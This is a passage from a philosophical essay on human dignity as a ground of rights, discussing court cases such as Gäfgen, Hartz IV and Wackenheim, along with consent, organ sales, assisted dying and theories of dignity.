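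Power-Forde thought it would be degrading to deny prisoners all hope. That is true if the state tells a man that he is beyond redemption, but a judge could tell him that he may well become a good person and that his sentence is still the punishment for murder. On the inviolability account, the prisoner's guilt makes him liable to punishment, but the state may not imprison him longer than he deserves just to deter others. Detaining him because he is dangerous is harder to justify on this account, since that also harms him for other people's sake.

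### Enough to live on

In 2005 Germany introduced a new benefit for people who could work but couldn't support themselves. A single adult in the west of the country received 345 euros a month, plus housing and heating costs. A child under fourteen received 207 euros, which was 60 per cent of the adult rate, though parliament had not worked out what children need. About 6.7 million people came to depend on these benefits, according to ESCR-Net's *Hartz IV GFCC, Judgment of the First Senate of 09 February 2010*.

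The German Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 9 February 2010*, declared the rules unconstitutional. It held that the state must protect human dignity as well as refrain from attacking it, by making sure everyone in need has enough to live on. This covers food, clothing, housing, heating, hygiene and health. It also covers keeping up relationships and taking some part in social, cultural and political life, because human beings necessarily live in relation to others.

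The judges insisted that people must have a legal claim to this minimum. The state can't tell a hungry man to try a charity, since the charity might turn him away and he would have no right to complain. He would be like the servant in Feinberg's Nowheresville, who can be grateful for what he receives but can't demand it.

The judges left parliament to calculate how much money dignity requires, because they thought the constitution contained no such figure. Parliament had to base the amount on people's real needs, using a sound method, and update it when prices changed. It has less discretion over what people need to survive than over what they need for a social life. The court gave parliament until the end of 2010 to pass new rules, and upheld its revised method in 2014. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 18 July 2012*, the court also found that cash benefits for asylum seekers were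 evidently insufficient because they had not changed since 1993, and stressed that the minimum is a human right.

Parliament therefore may not let someone go hungry, but it may decide whether a benefit should cover a monthly bus pass or a few single tickets. It has no similar discretion over torture, which is banned entirely. The duties differ because any government can stop torturing people today, whereas what it can provide depends on how rich the country is and what else its citizens need.

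Kant's duty to help explains why we should care whether others have enough, but it leaves each person some freedom to decide whom to help and how much, so it doesn't obviously give a poor man a claim to anything. Feinberg and Waldron can explain why he should have a claim, but not how large it should be. The humiliation account explains well why food and shelter aren't enough. A girl who eats properly but can never go on a school trip or to a friend's birthday party may still be ashamed in front of her classmates. The account also explains why it matters how help is given, since officials could pay her mother every euro she was due and still treat her like a beggar.

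Inviolability only restricts what people may do to each other, so it doesn't require anyone to provide anything. Nozick thought that people's rights over their earnings were also constraints of this kind, and he compared taxing those earnings to forced labour. If he was right, a state that taxed workers to feed the poor would be violating dignity. Kamm's account doesn't imply this, but it needs another account to explain why the state should feed the poor.

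### Where the accounts agree

The table assumes, in the first case, that the boy is still alive and that the police have nothing else left to try.

| | Worth without price | Rank or standing | Inviolability | Protection from humiliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torturing a kidnapper to save a child | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear, since he is not innocent | Forbidden, but perhaps not at any cost |
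| Slapping someone in custody | Forbidden | Forbidden | Hardly relevant | Forbidden |
| Killing an attacker when necessary | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted, if done without contempt |
| Imprisoning an offender | Permitted, for what he did | Permitted, after a fair hearing | Permitted, if he is guilty | Permitted, in decent conditions |
| Imprisoning him for life with no review | Disputed | Forbidden | Depends on why the state keeps him | Forbidden, if it writes him off |
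| Giving people in need enough to live on | Required, but perhaps not as a right | Required as a right | Not required | Required |

The accounts agree most about what we may do to people. Someone can believe in human dignity without being a pacifist or wanting to abolish prisons. The accounts differ most over what we must provide and how we may treat people who are guilty but helpless.

Someone who accepts all the courts' decisions can defend them most easily by appealing to rank or standing, partly because that account leaves so much open. To say that the Bouyid brothers can demand not to be slapped, we must already believe that slapping them is wrong. Inviolability helps least with these cases, but it was designed for a different problem. It explains better than humiliation does why Ruth may not kill a stranger to save five hostages, even if she does it in tears.

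### When one person's dignity is in the way of another's

The German constitution requires the state both to respect human dignity and to protect it. In Gäfgen's case these duties seemed to conflict. The boy had dignity too, and Daschner thought that the only way to protect it was to threaten Gäfgen, who was violating it. Even if human dignity takes priority over everything else, that doesn't settle what to do when one person's dignity conflicts with another's.

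One solution is to weigh the two, but this gives up the absolute ban on torture. Weighing would clearly favor saving the boy, who was innocent and had his whole life to lose, while Gäfgen was guilty and would have recovered from the pain. But a police chief who reasons this way would also have to consider torturing Gäfgen's mother if that would save enough children.

The courts instead gave priority to the duty to respect dignity, and let the state protect people only by means that this duty allows. One advantage is that the state can always comply, since the police can always refrain from torture but can't rescue everyone at once. Duties to provide can conflict with each other. If a nurse has two helpless patients to wash and time for only one, she may have to choose, and the patient who waits can't complain that she ignored his dignity.

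However, a rule that is easy to comply with can still be the wrong rule. Walen's ranking of claims against harm above claims to rescue helps less here than it did with Ruth, because Gäfgen had put the boy in danger himself and owed the police an answer. To defend an absolute ban in his case, we have to explain why it is wrong to torture even a guilty man who could end the torture by doing his duty. The best explanation is probably that the torturer tries to destroy his victim's power to decide, which is more than anyone needs to do to stop an attacker with a knife.

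To uphold the ban, the Frankfurt court convicted the detective of coercion and Daschner of inciting him to it. But it recognised that they had been exhausted and had wanted only to save the boy, so it cautioned them and imposed small fines, payable only if they offended again. This treats what they did as wrong but partly excusable, which is coherent because we can forgive people for doing things they had no right to do.

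It is less clear that the punishment showed enough respect for the ban. The European Court found the fines disproportionately light, as REDRESS's *Gäfgen v Germany (third party intervention)* reports, and Daschner later became head of another police department. Another officer in his position might conclude that torture is forbidden but not treated as a serious offence. Gäfgen's own trial also involved a compromise. The German courts excluded the confessions the police had obtained through the threat, but not the physical evidence it led them to, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Threat of Torture during Interrogation Amounts to Inhuman Treatment*. A majority of the European judges accepted that the trial was fair. So people can agree that a ban is absolute and still disagree about what should happen after someone breaks it.

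The threat didn't save the boy, because he had been dead for days. Daschner's heads of department had repeatedly opposed his order. They wanted to keep questioning Gäfgen and to confront him with the boy's family. In real cases, officials seldom know that a child is alive, that the suspect knows where he is and that nothing gentler will work. This is a strong reason to forbid them to torture anyone, whatever they believe.

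But it doesn't settle what they should do if they *do* know all this. Someone who thinks the ban is absolute must then accept that the boy will die. She can say that the boy had a claim to everything the police were permitted to do for him, which didn't include torturing a man. But his parents could reasonably ask why the kidnapper's claims should limit their son's.

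## Can people give up their own dignity by consent?

Unlike Gäfgen, who never agreed to what the police did to him, Manuel Wackenheim agreed to let strangers throw him, and he went to court so that he could continue. Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, started in July 1991 with a company that staged "dwarf-tossing" shows in discotheques. He wore a padded suit like an American football player's, and customers picked him up by a handle and threw him onto an air bed.

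That October the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town south of Paris, banned one of the shows. A court in Versailles annulled the ban because nothing suggested that the show would cause disorder, but the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reinstated it. In *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995), it ruled that respect for human dignity is part of the public order that mayors must protect, and that the show violated dignity by its very nature because spectators used a disabled person as a projectile. Wackenheim took part freely, for pay and with protection against injury, but the judges thought this made no difference.

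Wackenheim said that it was the ban that injured his dignity. Patrick Frydman, the member of the court who gave it an independent opinion on the case, took this seriously. Frydman (1995) reports in *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine* that Wackenheim had been lonely and out of work before the shows, which gave him colleagues, 20,000 francs a month and his first real ambitions. He lost all this when mayors began banning them. The interior minister, who had encouraged the bans, could hardly offer him a police job instead, because the police had a minimum height requirement.

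Wackenheim then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that there was no work for dwarves in France and that "dignity consists in having a job". *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002) doesn't settle whether he was right, because the committee considered only his discrimination complaint on its merits. It rejected that complaint because it thought only people with dwarfism could be thrown in this way, so France had an objective reason for treating them differently.

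Wackenheim's claim is too strong, since unemployed people have as much human dignity as anyone else. But on Etinson's account, depriving someone of a job can degrade him, so France may have lowered Wackenheim's social standing to protect his dignity.

### Does dignity protect choices or limit them?

Beyleveld and Brownsword, in *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw*, distinguish two conceptions of dignity that give different answers in cases like this one. In the first, human dignity as empowerment, dignity is the basis of people's rights, including the right to run their own lives. In the second, human dignity as constraint, it limits what people may choose, even when the choice affects only themselves.

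If dignity empowers people, an act doesn't wrong someone who validly consents to it. A surgeon who cuts a woman open without her consent assaults her, but if she agrees to the operation, she waives her right not to be cut, which releases him from his duty not to cut her. The waiver is valid only if she understands what she is agreeing to, is able to decide, and isn't acting under threat. She doesn't give up her dignity by waiving the right, because doing so is one way of using her standing to claim. Similarly, if Smith owes Jones five dollars, only Jones can release him from the debt. Kleingeld's test for using someone merely as a means also favours Wackenheim, provided that the customers would have stopped if he had refused.

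Frydman thinks dignity constrains people. In his view, it belongs to the humanity that Wackenheim shares with everyone else, so Wackenheim can't release anyone from respecting it. Frydman points out that courts punish violence even when the victim submitted to it, and that the law requires drivers to wear seat belts for their own protection. He also thinks the company made matters worse by paying Wackenheim, because dignity should not be for sale.

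The comparison with seat belts doesn't help much. A seat belt protects something most drivers value and inconveniences them little, whereas the ban took away Wackenheim's living. The ban also wasn't meant to keep him safe, as Frydman accepts. Frydman needs an argument that a person can violate his own dignity when nobody has forced or deceived him.

### Can people owe respect to themselves?

Kant thought people could have duties to themselves. But this idea has an odd consequence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* illustrates with a debt. If you owe me five dollars, I can let you off. If I owe myself five dollars, it seems that I can let myself off whenever I like, and then it is hard to see how the debt ever bound me.

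Kant, in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, admits that it seems absurd to say that a man can injure himself. He answers that each person's humanity has been entrusted to him to preserve. A trustee can't give away the money in his care, even if he wants to. But trustees look after money for somebody else, and Kant doesn't say here who that is. A believer may say that it is God. If it is the person himself, Kant still has to explain how a man can injure himself.

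Kant's best-known duty of this kind is the duty not to be servile. He tells his readers not to become other men's vassals or let others trample on their rights with impunity. He also warns them against flattery, begging and kneeling, and even against crying out in pain. He writes that "whoever makes himself a worm cannot complain when he is then trampled underfoot."

That last remark can't be right if nobody can lose their human dignity. If Larry Hope had grovelled for water, the guards would still have owed it to him. A man who screams when he breaks his leg has lost some composure, but he hasn't betrayed his humanity.

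Hill's *Servility and self-respect* gives a better account of what is wrong with servility. One of its examples is a wife who defers to her husband in everything. She wears the clothes he likes, entertains his friends, and moves to another city for his job with little thought for her own friends. She is happy, and if she sacrifices only her own interests, it is hard to see what right anyone has to complain.

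Hill argues that the deferential wife's fault lies in how she regards her rights, not in how often she gives way. Another wife might know that she has an equal say in where they live, care about having it, and still waive that right by agreeing to move because the job means so much to her husband. The deferential wife doesn't think she has an equal say, or doesn't think it matters much. If she doesn't know that her husband owes her an equal say, she can hardly release him from that obligation, so her going along isn't valid consent.

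Someone who thinks that dignity protects choice can use this to explain what is wrong with servility, because people need to know their rights before they can decide what to do with them. It also counts in Wackenheim's favour, since he had enough sense of his own rights to take his case through the French courts and on to the United Nations.

### Selling oneself and selling a kidney

Suppose Nora agrees to become a rich man's slave if he pays for her brother's medical treatment. She understands the bargain and nobody has threatened her. If valid consent always removed the wrong, he could lawfully own her.

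But someone who cares about Nora's choices also has to consider the ones she will make next year. Unlike a servant, a slave can't leave whenever she likes. If Nora became a slave, her owner would be entitled to ignore everything she said from then on because of something she said once. She would be giving up the standing that lets people waive rights. Even den Hartogh, who holds that people can normally waive their rights, thinks the respect due to human beings may be one good reason to treat such a contract as void.

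So at least one right can't be waived. This middle view keeps most of what is attractive about empowerment, but the argument for it covers few cases. It doesn't cover Wackenheim, for example, who could have resigned after any show. Frydman suggests that people can't waive the right against degrading treatment either, but that assumes the treatment is still degrading after they have agreed to it. An actor who slaps a colleague in a play may hit her as hard as Mohamed Bouyid said he was hit in a Brussels police station, yet nobody thinks the slap degrades her.

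The argument about Nora doesn't rule out her selling a kidney, because the buyer gets no power over her. Kant would have forbidden it anyway. He says that giving away or selling a tooth to be implanted in someone else's jaw is a kind of partial self-murder, though he allows the amputation of a diseased limb and thinks selling one's hair is only slightly blameworthy. Since he condemns the gift as well as the sale, he would presumably also have condemned Nora for giving her brother a kidney to save his life, a view hardly anyone now accepts.

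If the gift is permissible, whatever is wrong with the sale must have something to do with the money. Frydman's remark that dignity is not for sale suggests a reason, but Nora is selling a kidney, and putting a price on it need not mean putting a price on her. Kidneys have equivalents, since her brother would be just as well off with a suitable one from somebody else.

Nora may be selling her kidney only because she can't pay the rent, and a buyer who offers her very little is taking advantage of this. That is a good reason to worry about her consent. But a ban alone still leaves her unable to pay the rent, much as the French ban left Wackenheim without work. A state that takes away a desperate person's best option in the name of dignity should offer her a better one.

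Den Hartogh notes that international agreements on medical ethics ban the sale of organs as a violation of human dignity. His more general worry about such bans is that people who care above all about showing respect may sacrifice what really matters for the sake of its symbols. What counts as showing respect is often a matter of convention. Feinberg gives the example of someone who refuses to let doctors use his organs after his death because that would treat the human body as a commodity. Feinberg calls this sentimentality, and den Hartogh suggests it could also be called idolatry.

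Den Hartogh then asks us to suppose that only paying for dead people's organs would provide enough for every patient who needs one. Many people feel that such a market fails to respect the corpse. He allows for this feeling, and may share it, but thinks we should permit the market, since the patients are persons themselves, while a corpse matters because of its connection with a person.

This argument is convincing about corpses, but it doesn't settle whether Nora may sell her kidney while she is alive, because then there are real interests on both sides. It also doesn't make slavery acceptable, since, as den Hartogh says, it isn't a mere convention that slaves lack dignity.

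### Ending a life for one's own good

Both sides of the debate about assisted dying appeal to dignity, which makes some people suspect that the word is empty. Irene has an incurable disease that is slowly paralysing her, and she asks her doctor for a drug to end her life. Her daughter thinks the doctor would respect Irene's dignity by agreeing, while her son thinks the doctor would be helping Irene to violate it.

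Kant would side with the son. He argues that someone who kills himself to escape a miserable life uses himself merely as a means of keeping his condition bearable until the end. McMahan (2017), in *Human Dignity, Suicide, and Assisting Others to Die*, replies that you use someone as a means only if you need them to be there. Someone who grabs a bystander as a shield needs the bystander's body, but Irene wants to end her suffering by no longer being there to suffer. McMahan adds that she wants to die for her own sake, so she must think that she matters.

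In *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999), David Velleman defends a version of Kant's view that relies less on the idea of use. While he was having chemotherapy, Velleman listened to a colleague defend his own right to smoke and die early. The colleague thought the pleasure of smoking made up for the years he would lose. Velleman felt insulted, and he tries to explain why.

Velleman distinguishes what is good *for* a person from the value *in* a person. Following Darwall, he says that something is good for Irene if it makes sense to want it for her sake. So if she were worth nothing, it wouldn't matter whether her life went well or badly. He infers that we can't weigh her good against her own value, just as we can't weigh a tool's usefulness against the purpose that makes it useful. On this view, ending her life because it contains more bad than good would trade a person for something that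 matters only because she does.

This is also why Velleman doesn't think Irene's consent settles the question. He accepts that she is usually the best judge of what is good for her, and that others should often let her make her own mistakes about it. But the value in her is the value of being a person, which everyone shares, so her opinion of it has no special authority. Kamm had suggested that someone in unbearable pain could "decline the honor of being a person". Velleman replies that people can decline an honour because it benefits them, but dignity isn't a benefit to anyone.

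Velleman seems right that Irene's good matters because she matters, but it doesn't follow that nobody may end her life for her good. Rex's owner may agree, because he matters to her, to have a vet put him down and spare him a week of agony. A Kantian will say that persons are owed respect as well as care, but the doctor who helps Irene die is also doing what she has asked. Velleman needs a further argument to show that this is disrespectful.

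McMahan also argues that if no amount of happiness can outweigh a person's dignity, nobody may risk her life for pleasure, even by driving to the shop for ice cream. Velleman could reply that the driver isn't trying to die, but neither was his colleague who smoked, and Velleman calls smoking for such reasons a vice. In another of McMahan's cases, a soldier dies by throwing himself on a grenade that would otherwise have torn off his comrades' limbs without killing them. Most of us would call him a hero. Kant left open whether it is wrong to go to certain death to save one's country.

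One of McMahan's objections doesn't apply to Velleman's view, though. McMahan says the view would require doctors to save one person's life rather than prevent hundreds of people from becoming paralysed. But Velleman denies that respecting people's dignity always means keeping them alive. He even thinks dignity can sometimes justify death. If pain is so bad that a patient can think of nothing else, he argues, it has already destroyed her ability to set herself goals. Ending her life may then be a way of respecting what she was, which he compares to burning a tattered flag.

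This exception fits badly with consent, because it applies when the patient is least able to consent. Velleman accepts this, and says that such decisions belong to the twilight of a person's autonomy. The comparison with the flag is also alarming, because a woman with advanced dementia who has permanently lost her ability to reason may still enjoy her meals, whereas a flag has no experiences at all.

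When Irene says that she wants to die with dignity, she may mean something else, perhaps that she hates having other people wash her. That would be a loss of personal dignity, not of human dignity, though Irene knows better than anyone how much it means to her. In *Against the Right to Die*, Velleman worries that talk of dignity flatters a culture obsessed with youth and independence, and says that a dignity incompatible with being cared for is not worth having. That is a good reason for Irene's children to tell her that she is no less a person for needing help, but it isn't obviously a reason to overrule her if she still wants to die.

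### Does the choice wrong anyone else?

Watt (2020), in *The Dignity of Human Life*, holds that an indignity is still an indignity when the person consents to it. Some writers have suggested that people could volunteer in advance to undergo dangerous experiments or surrogate pregnancy if they ever became permanently unconscious. Watt thinks this would violate their dignity even if they had asked for it. She also argues that if a society helps a patient to die on the grounds that life in her condition has no dignity, while telling healthy people who feel suicidal that their lives are still worth living, it insults others with the same disease.

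This second argument depends on what is owed to other people, not on a duty to oneself. Irene can waive her own right to life, but she can't waive her neighbour's claim not to be told that his life is worthless. Frydman makes a similar argument about dwarf-tossing: one man's advantage should not come before the need to prevent the humiliation of a whole community. The actress Mimie Mathy, who has dwarfism, and a national association of people of short stature both condemned the shows. The association said that everyone would have protested if the victim had been an animal.

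Whether Irene's doctor insults anyone depends on why he helps her. He may think lives like hers are worthless, or he may have no opinion about that and believe the decision is hers. Watt allows patients to refuse burdensome treatment, and a doctor who switches off a ventilator at a patient's request doesn't insult everyone else who uses one. But if the law offers this help only to people who are ill or disabled, those people may reasonably ask why it singles them out, and "because it is their decision" can't be the whole answer. The state would also have to address how likely other suicidal people are to recover.

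The insult is easier to see in Wackenheim's case. According to Frydman, the advertisements played on curiosity about physical abnormalities, and the shows encouraged the feeling that disabled people are second-rate human beings. He won't compare Wackenheim to a circus performer fired from a cannon, because members of the audience, many of them more or less drunk, threw him.

The argument from the group explains why a public show might be wrong when the same game among friends would not be. But it needs limits, or a comedian with dwarfism would have to get other people's permission to joke about his height. It also justifies the ban as protection for other people with dwarfism, whereas France told the UN committee that the ban upheld Wackenheim's own right to respect for his dignity. If the ban's real purpose was to protect others, the state took away one man's living for their benefit and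 owed him compensation or another job.

A court in Marseille took a third view when it struck down a similar ban in Aix-en-Provence, holding that the shows did not violate human dignity. On this view, Wackenheim's act was undignified but permissible, because looking ridiculous does not violate a person's dignity, and people are allowed to do it for money.

That seems right about Wackenheim, but it doesn't settle how to judge the customers. Some may have thrown him in good fun, as pupils throw wet sponges at a teacher at a school fair, and bought him a drink afterwards. Others may have enjoyed treating a disabled man as an object. He gave them all permission to throw him, but his consent couldn't turn contempt into respect. A mayor who objected to the contempt could have started with the advertising and the drunk customers, and let Wackenheim keep his job.

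## Is dignity the reason people have rights, or a name for that reason?

Wackenheim thought his dignity entitled him to keep his job, and the French judges thought it entitled the mayor to stop the show. Both sides assumed that what people may do depends on dignity. The German constitution of 1949 makes the same assumption when it declares human dignity inviolable and adds that the German people "therefore" acknowledge human rights. The European Union's charter of rights repeats the statement about dignity but, as den Hartogh points out, leaves out the "therefore".

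Suppose someone asks why the guards owed Larry Hope water, and a lawyer answers, "Because he had dignity." She could mean any of four things:

- Hope's dignity is the ground of his rights. It is the basic fact about him that gives him rights.
- Dignity is an intermediate step. Something else about Hope, such as his ability to reason, gives him dignity, and his dignity gives him rights.
- "Dignity" is a placeholder. Something about Hope gives him rights, and the word marks where that reason belongs without telling us what it is.
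- Dignity is a summary. Having dignity just *is* having certain rights, so her answer explains no more than the remark that a man has no wife because he is a bachelor.

Feinberg leaned towards the summary view when he suggested that respect for persons "may simply be respect for their rights". Waldron's view is close to this, since he thinks rights spell out the high rank that everyone now holds.

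Tasioulas, in *On the Foundations of Human Rights*, offers a counterexample. A man raised to look down on Black people disowns these attitudes and violates nobody's human rights, but he is cold to his Black neighbours and distressed by the thought of his child marrying a Black person. He doesn't regard his neighbours as equals, yet it is hard to name a right of theirs that he has breached. We could invent a right that other people have the proper feelings about us, but the main reason to believe in it would be that it saves the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jack Donnelly's claim that some cultures have had an idea of human dignity but no idea of rights. If he is right, people can understand dignity without having a list of rights for it to summarise.

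### The buck-passing argument

Den Hartogh accepts that people have dignity but denies that it gives them rights. He starts with a man who helps an old lady across a busy street and, when asked why, replies that it was his duty. We had hoped he did it because she needed help. He probably did, and by mentioning his duty he told us only that he had a moral reason, not what it was. "Duty" is here what the philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls a buck-passing concept, because calling an act a duty means that there are reasons to do it but doesn't add another. Similarly, a toothache hurts, which is a reason to see a dentist, and the fact that it is bad is not a second reason.

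In outline, den Hartogh's argument that dignity passes the buck in the same way is this:

1. A being has rights because of certain characteristics, such as its interests or its capacity to govern itself.
2. Those same characteristics settle whether it has dignity.
3. So among the beings with these characteristics, dignity never separates those who have the rights from those who don't.
4. So beings have rights because of these characteristics, and not because they also have dignity.

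If dignity separated those who have rights from those who don't, two creatures could have the same interest in avoiding pain, yet only one creature's pain would count. Kant believed something like this. He condemned cruelty to animals because it makes people less sensitive to human suffering. Den Hartogh thinks this overlooks the obvious reason not to kick a dog, which is that it hurts the dog. Rocks have no rights because they have no interests to protect, not because they are an inferior kind of thing.

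On his view, the characteristics that give people rights also make them worthy of respect, and to say that people have dignity is to state this further truth about them. Dignity and rights therefore have the same source, and neither is the source of the other.

### Why ice floats

The conclusion could be false even if the first three steps are true. Ice floats on water because it is less dense, and it is less dense because its molecules lock into an open lattice that takes up more room. Among pieces of ice with this lattice, density never separates those that float from those that sink, and a chemist who knows about the lattice can work out that the ice will float. But the ice still floats because of its density, since the lattice makes it float by making it less dense.

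Ice floats because of its crystal lattice and cork because it is full of air, but in both cases the result is a density lower than water's. Someone who knew only about ice crystals would miss what the two have in common. In the same way, one person might have dignity because she can reason and another because he can love his sister, and dignity could explain why both have rights.

Den Hartogh is right that dignity need not be an additional reason. Nobody should count Hope's humanity and his dignity as two reasons to bring him water, just as nobody should count the ice's lattice and its density as two separate forces pushing it up. But dignity can still help to explain why Hope should be given water, as density helps to explain why ice floats.

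An intermediate step doesn't always explain anything, though. In a play by Molière, a medical student says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, which only restates that it puts them to sleep. Density does help explain why things float, because we can define it as mass divided by volume and measure it without checking whether anything floats. If all we can say about dignity is that whoever has it has rights, it explains rights no better than the sleep-inducing power explains sleep. Anyone who defends dignity as an intermediate step has to say what else it is.

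### What could dignity add?

In Gilabert's analysis of the main human rights documents, people have dignity because of some of their general features, and they have rights because they have dignity. But he adds that these features also help determine which kinds of respect and help others owe. A prisoner's need for company, for example, helps explain why nobody may keep him in isolation for years. Dignity itself then explains rather little. It may add only that others must take his need into account.

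Velleman thinks this addition is essential. His argument against ending a person's life for their own good rests on the same thought, that "your interests matter because you matter". Den Hartogh responds by asking whether "you matter" and "your interests matter" are two truths or the same truth stated twice.

If someone can accept that a patient's interests matter but deny that she does, the two claims are different. A hospital manager might care how much pain and happiness there is on his wards, but not whose it is. He would let one patient, Ana, suffer any loss if another, Ben, gained slightly more by it. He takes all of Ana's interests into account, yet he seems not to recognise that Ana herself matters. Tasioulas calls it a "travesty" to detach interests from the people who have them in order to maximise the total. If Tasioulas is right, "Ana matters" means more than "Ana's interests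 matter".

Den Hartogh could reply with an argument that Tasioulas himself makes. Against philosophers who think rights can't rest on interests, Tasioulas argues that we don't have to respond to interests by adding them up. So den Hartogh could say, without appealing to dignity, that the manager has misunderstood how to respond to interests. But we would still want to know why it is a misunderstanding. The natural answer is that each interest belongs to a person who counts separately from everyone else.

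Tasioulas concludes that dignity and interests ground human rights together. His argument for a right to health care would go roughly like this. In a given historical period, health care serves basic interests of every human being. Each person's interest is important enough to justify imposing duties on others, who can feasibly carry them out. So everyone living then has a right to health care. Dignity is part of the argument's background rather than one of its premises, because only beings whose lives have value in themselves can have rights, and having human dignity is one way of meeting this condition.

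The second step of the buck-passing argument does not apply to this account. For Tasioulas, a woman has dignity because she is human, but she has a right to health care partly because of what illness would do to her, so different facts explain her dignity and her right. The account also explains why nobody can work out a list of rights from the idea of dignity alone. However, it shares the problems of basing dignity on membership of a species. And since Tasioulas allows that animals may have rights without human dignity, a creature seems to need moral status to have rights. Human dignity would then be the form that moral status takes in humans.

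James Griffin gives dignity a more definite content in *On Human Rights* (2008), where he identifies the dignity that matters for human rights with normative agency, roughly the capacity to choose and pursue one's own idea of a worthwhile life. Kiyama explains in *How Should Human Dignity be a Ground for Human Rights?* (2023) that Griffin adds "practicalities", facts about human nature and society that fix where a right begins and ends. In Kiyama's example, an interest in knowledge might support a right to elementary school in Romania, but a right to learn from one's family in some communities in Brazil.

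This idea of dignity is clear, but like Kant's, it leaves out Mia and Daniel, and it has little to do with the pain of torture. Kiyama tries to include more people by making interests connected with equality a second ground.

For Griffin, dignity is agency, not a separate step between agency and rights. This may be why philosophers cite him on both sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who insist that dignity is the foundation of human rights, while den Hartogh cites him in support of the view that the characteristics said to give people dignity fully justify their rights. If dignity and agency are the same thing, these claims don't conflict. The remaining disagreement is about whether agency is the characteristic that justifies rights.

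### Human rights without a foundation in dignity

Valentini (2017), in *Dignity and human rights*, calls the link between human rights and inherent dignity "as popular as it is unhelpful". She warns that looking for the source of inherent dignity leads us "into deep metaphysical waters". In her view, human rights are instead the standards a state must meet to respect the status of the people under its authority.

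Hope's case fits this view well, since Alabama had almost complete power over him. The view also explains why people bring human rights complaints against governments and not against muggers. But Valentini holds that states have status dignity too, and that a state that violates human rights loses it and becomes liable to outside interference. Hope kept his unearned dignity even as a convict, so a status that can be forfeited by behaving badly must be something different. This is no objection by itself, because Valentini intends to describe a different kind of dignity. Valentini's view still has to explain why Alabama owed Hope this status, though. If the answer is something about Hope, we again have to say what about a person grounds rights.

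The philosopher John Rawls left dignity out of his account of human rights. According to *Should we take the human out of human rights?*, he thought talk of people being born equal in dignity expressed "liberal aspirations" too contentious to be the basis of a law for all peoples. The political theorist Charles Beitz starts from what human rights do in international politics, such as giving outsiders a reason to object when a government mistreats its people. We can then say what a human right is, and argue about which ones there should be, without first agreeing on a single value behind them all.

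This approach shows that we don't need the idea of dignity to say what human rights are. But if governments agreed to drop freedom from torture from the list, the practice would change, while the people they tortured would have the same complaint as before. Beitz can accept this, because their pain and terror would still be reasons against torturing them. He can still doubt that a single reason lies behind every right. His article *Human dignity in the theory of human rights* (2013) is subtitled "Nothing but a phrase?", though he ends up defending the idea of dignity.

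In *Why Dignity is not the Foundation of Human Rights*, Liosi (2016) rejects dignity as the foundation, whether it is understood as a status or a value, and proposes starting from duties instead. Any account that starts from duties has to avoid the situation in the imagined society of Nowheresville, where drivers have a duty to stop at red lights but don't owe it to one another.

### A word the drafters left open

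Den Hartogh reports Luban's suggestion that the people who wrote the human rights documents may have used "dignity" as a placeholder for whatever gives people rights, because they didn't want to commit themselves to a view about what that is.

The history supports him. In 1945 the South African statesman Jan Smuts drafted a preamble to the United Nations Charter that spoke of the sanctity of human personality. Two American editors, Virginia Gildersleeve and Elizabeth Reynard, found his draft too long and scholarly, and added "dignity" when they rewrote it. Charles Malik, a Lebanese philosopher who helped draft the Universal Declaration, wanted it to explain what the Charter meant by dignity and worth, but the other drafters refused. Beitz notes that they found it much easier to agree on the rights than on the principles behind them.

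Even if "dignity" is only a name for whatever gives people rights, the name can still carry information. Detectives who write "the murderer came in through the window" may not know who he is, but they already know that the death was no accident and roughly how tall he must be. Likewise, when governments agreed in 1966 that rights derive from the inherent dignity of the person, they were saying that rights come from something about people themselves and are not a favour from any government.

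But detectives can't arrest "the murderer" until they know who it is. Similarly, if "dignity" only stands for whatever gives people rights, it can't settle a disagreement about whether embryos have rights. Luban's suggestion is also only about what the drafters were doing. They may have left the ground of rights unstated because they couldn't agree on it, and that is not evidence that rights have no ground.

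Gilabert hopes dignity can do more than mark a gap in our explanation of rights. He thinks people with different religions and philosophies can share the idea, each defending it for their own reasons, and use it to argue for particular rights. Density was similarly useful long before anyone knew about molecules. But people could weigh things, whereas they have no agreed way to find out who has dignity. They can start from clear cases such as Hope's, where nearly everyone gives the same answer, but this will help least with disputed cases, where they most need a method.

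### Can people negotiate what dignity means?

In 2011, crowds across the Arab world demanded *karāma*, or dignity. Three years later, the Libyan general Khalifa Haftar used the same word when he named his military campaign Operation Dignity. A 2024 proposal defines dignity as getting what one feels one is due, and treats such disagreement as part of what dignity is. On this view, people have to negotiate what they are due with their employers, their governments and one another. They may demand equality in the name of dignity, among other things, but they have to win it politically.

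This is a believable account of many quarrels. A worker who misses a promotion may feel insulted if she expected it, but she may not mind if she thinks she wasn't good enough, even though her colleagues think she underrates herself.

It works much less well as an account of why people have rights. Hope felt that the guards owed him water, and the guards may have felt that he owed them obedience. If dignity is only a matter of what each side feels it is due, they are just bargaining, and the guards have far more power. The proposal does allow outsiders to persuade oppressed people that others owe them more than they think, but there is nothing to persuade them of unless others already owe them more.

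Zylberman had raised a similar problem for Bird's view of dignity as a social relation, objecting that it left nobody with grounds for asserting their dignity against mistreatment. The 2024 proposal's answer is that the moral force of dignity always came from outside the concept, and that people supply it by an act of political will. This answer is candid, but it means that dignity, understood this way, is not what gives anyone rights.

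In *Dignity and Rights* (2025), Zylberman argues that any view that makes dignity depend on social convention struggles to explain why dignity seems to bind people whatever their conventions are. He also thinks that the opposite view, on which people have dignity by nature and independently of their relations to others, struggles to explain why it matters so much whether others recognise it.

His answer is to compare dignity to solubility. Salt is soluble even in the packet, but it dissolves only when it meets water. Dignity and rights likewise exist before anyone recognises them, and other people's recognition completes them. On this view, Hope still had his dignity on the hitching post, but the guards kept it from becoming what it is meant to be in people's dealings with one another.

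Zylberman doesn't think that either dignity or rights can fully explain the other. He suspects that attempts to reduce such ideas to something simpler either leave out something essential or assume what they were supposed to explain. He thinks we should instead understand dignity and rights together, as we do buying and selling. That may be true, and it would explain why philosophers keep arguing about which comes first. But if each idea has to be understood through the other, a slave owner who doubts that his slaves have rights will learn little from hearing that they have dignity. He needs to know what about them gives them either one, and Zylberman sets that question aside.

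### Does dignity overrule rights?

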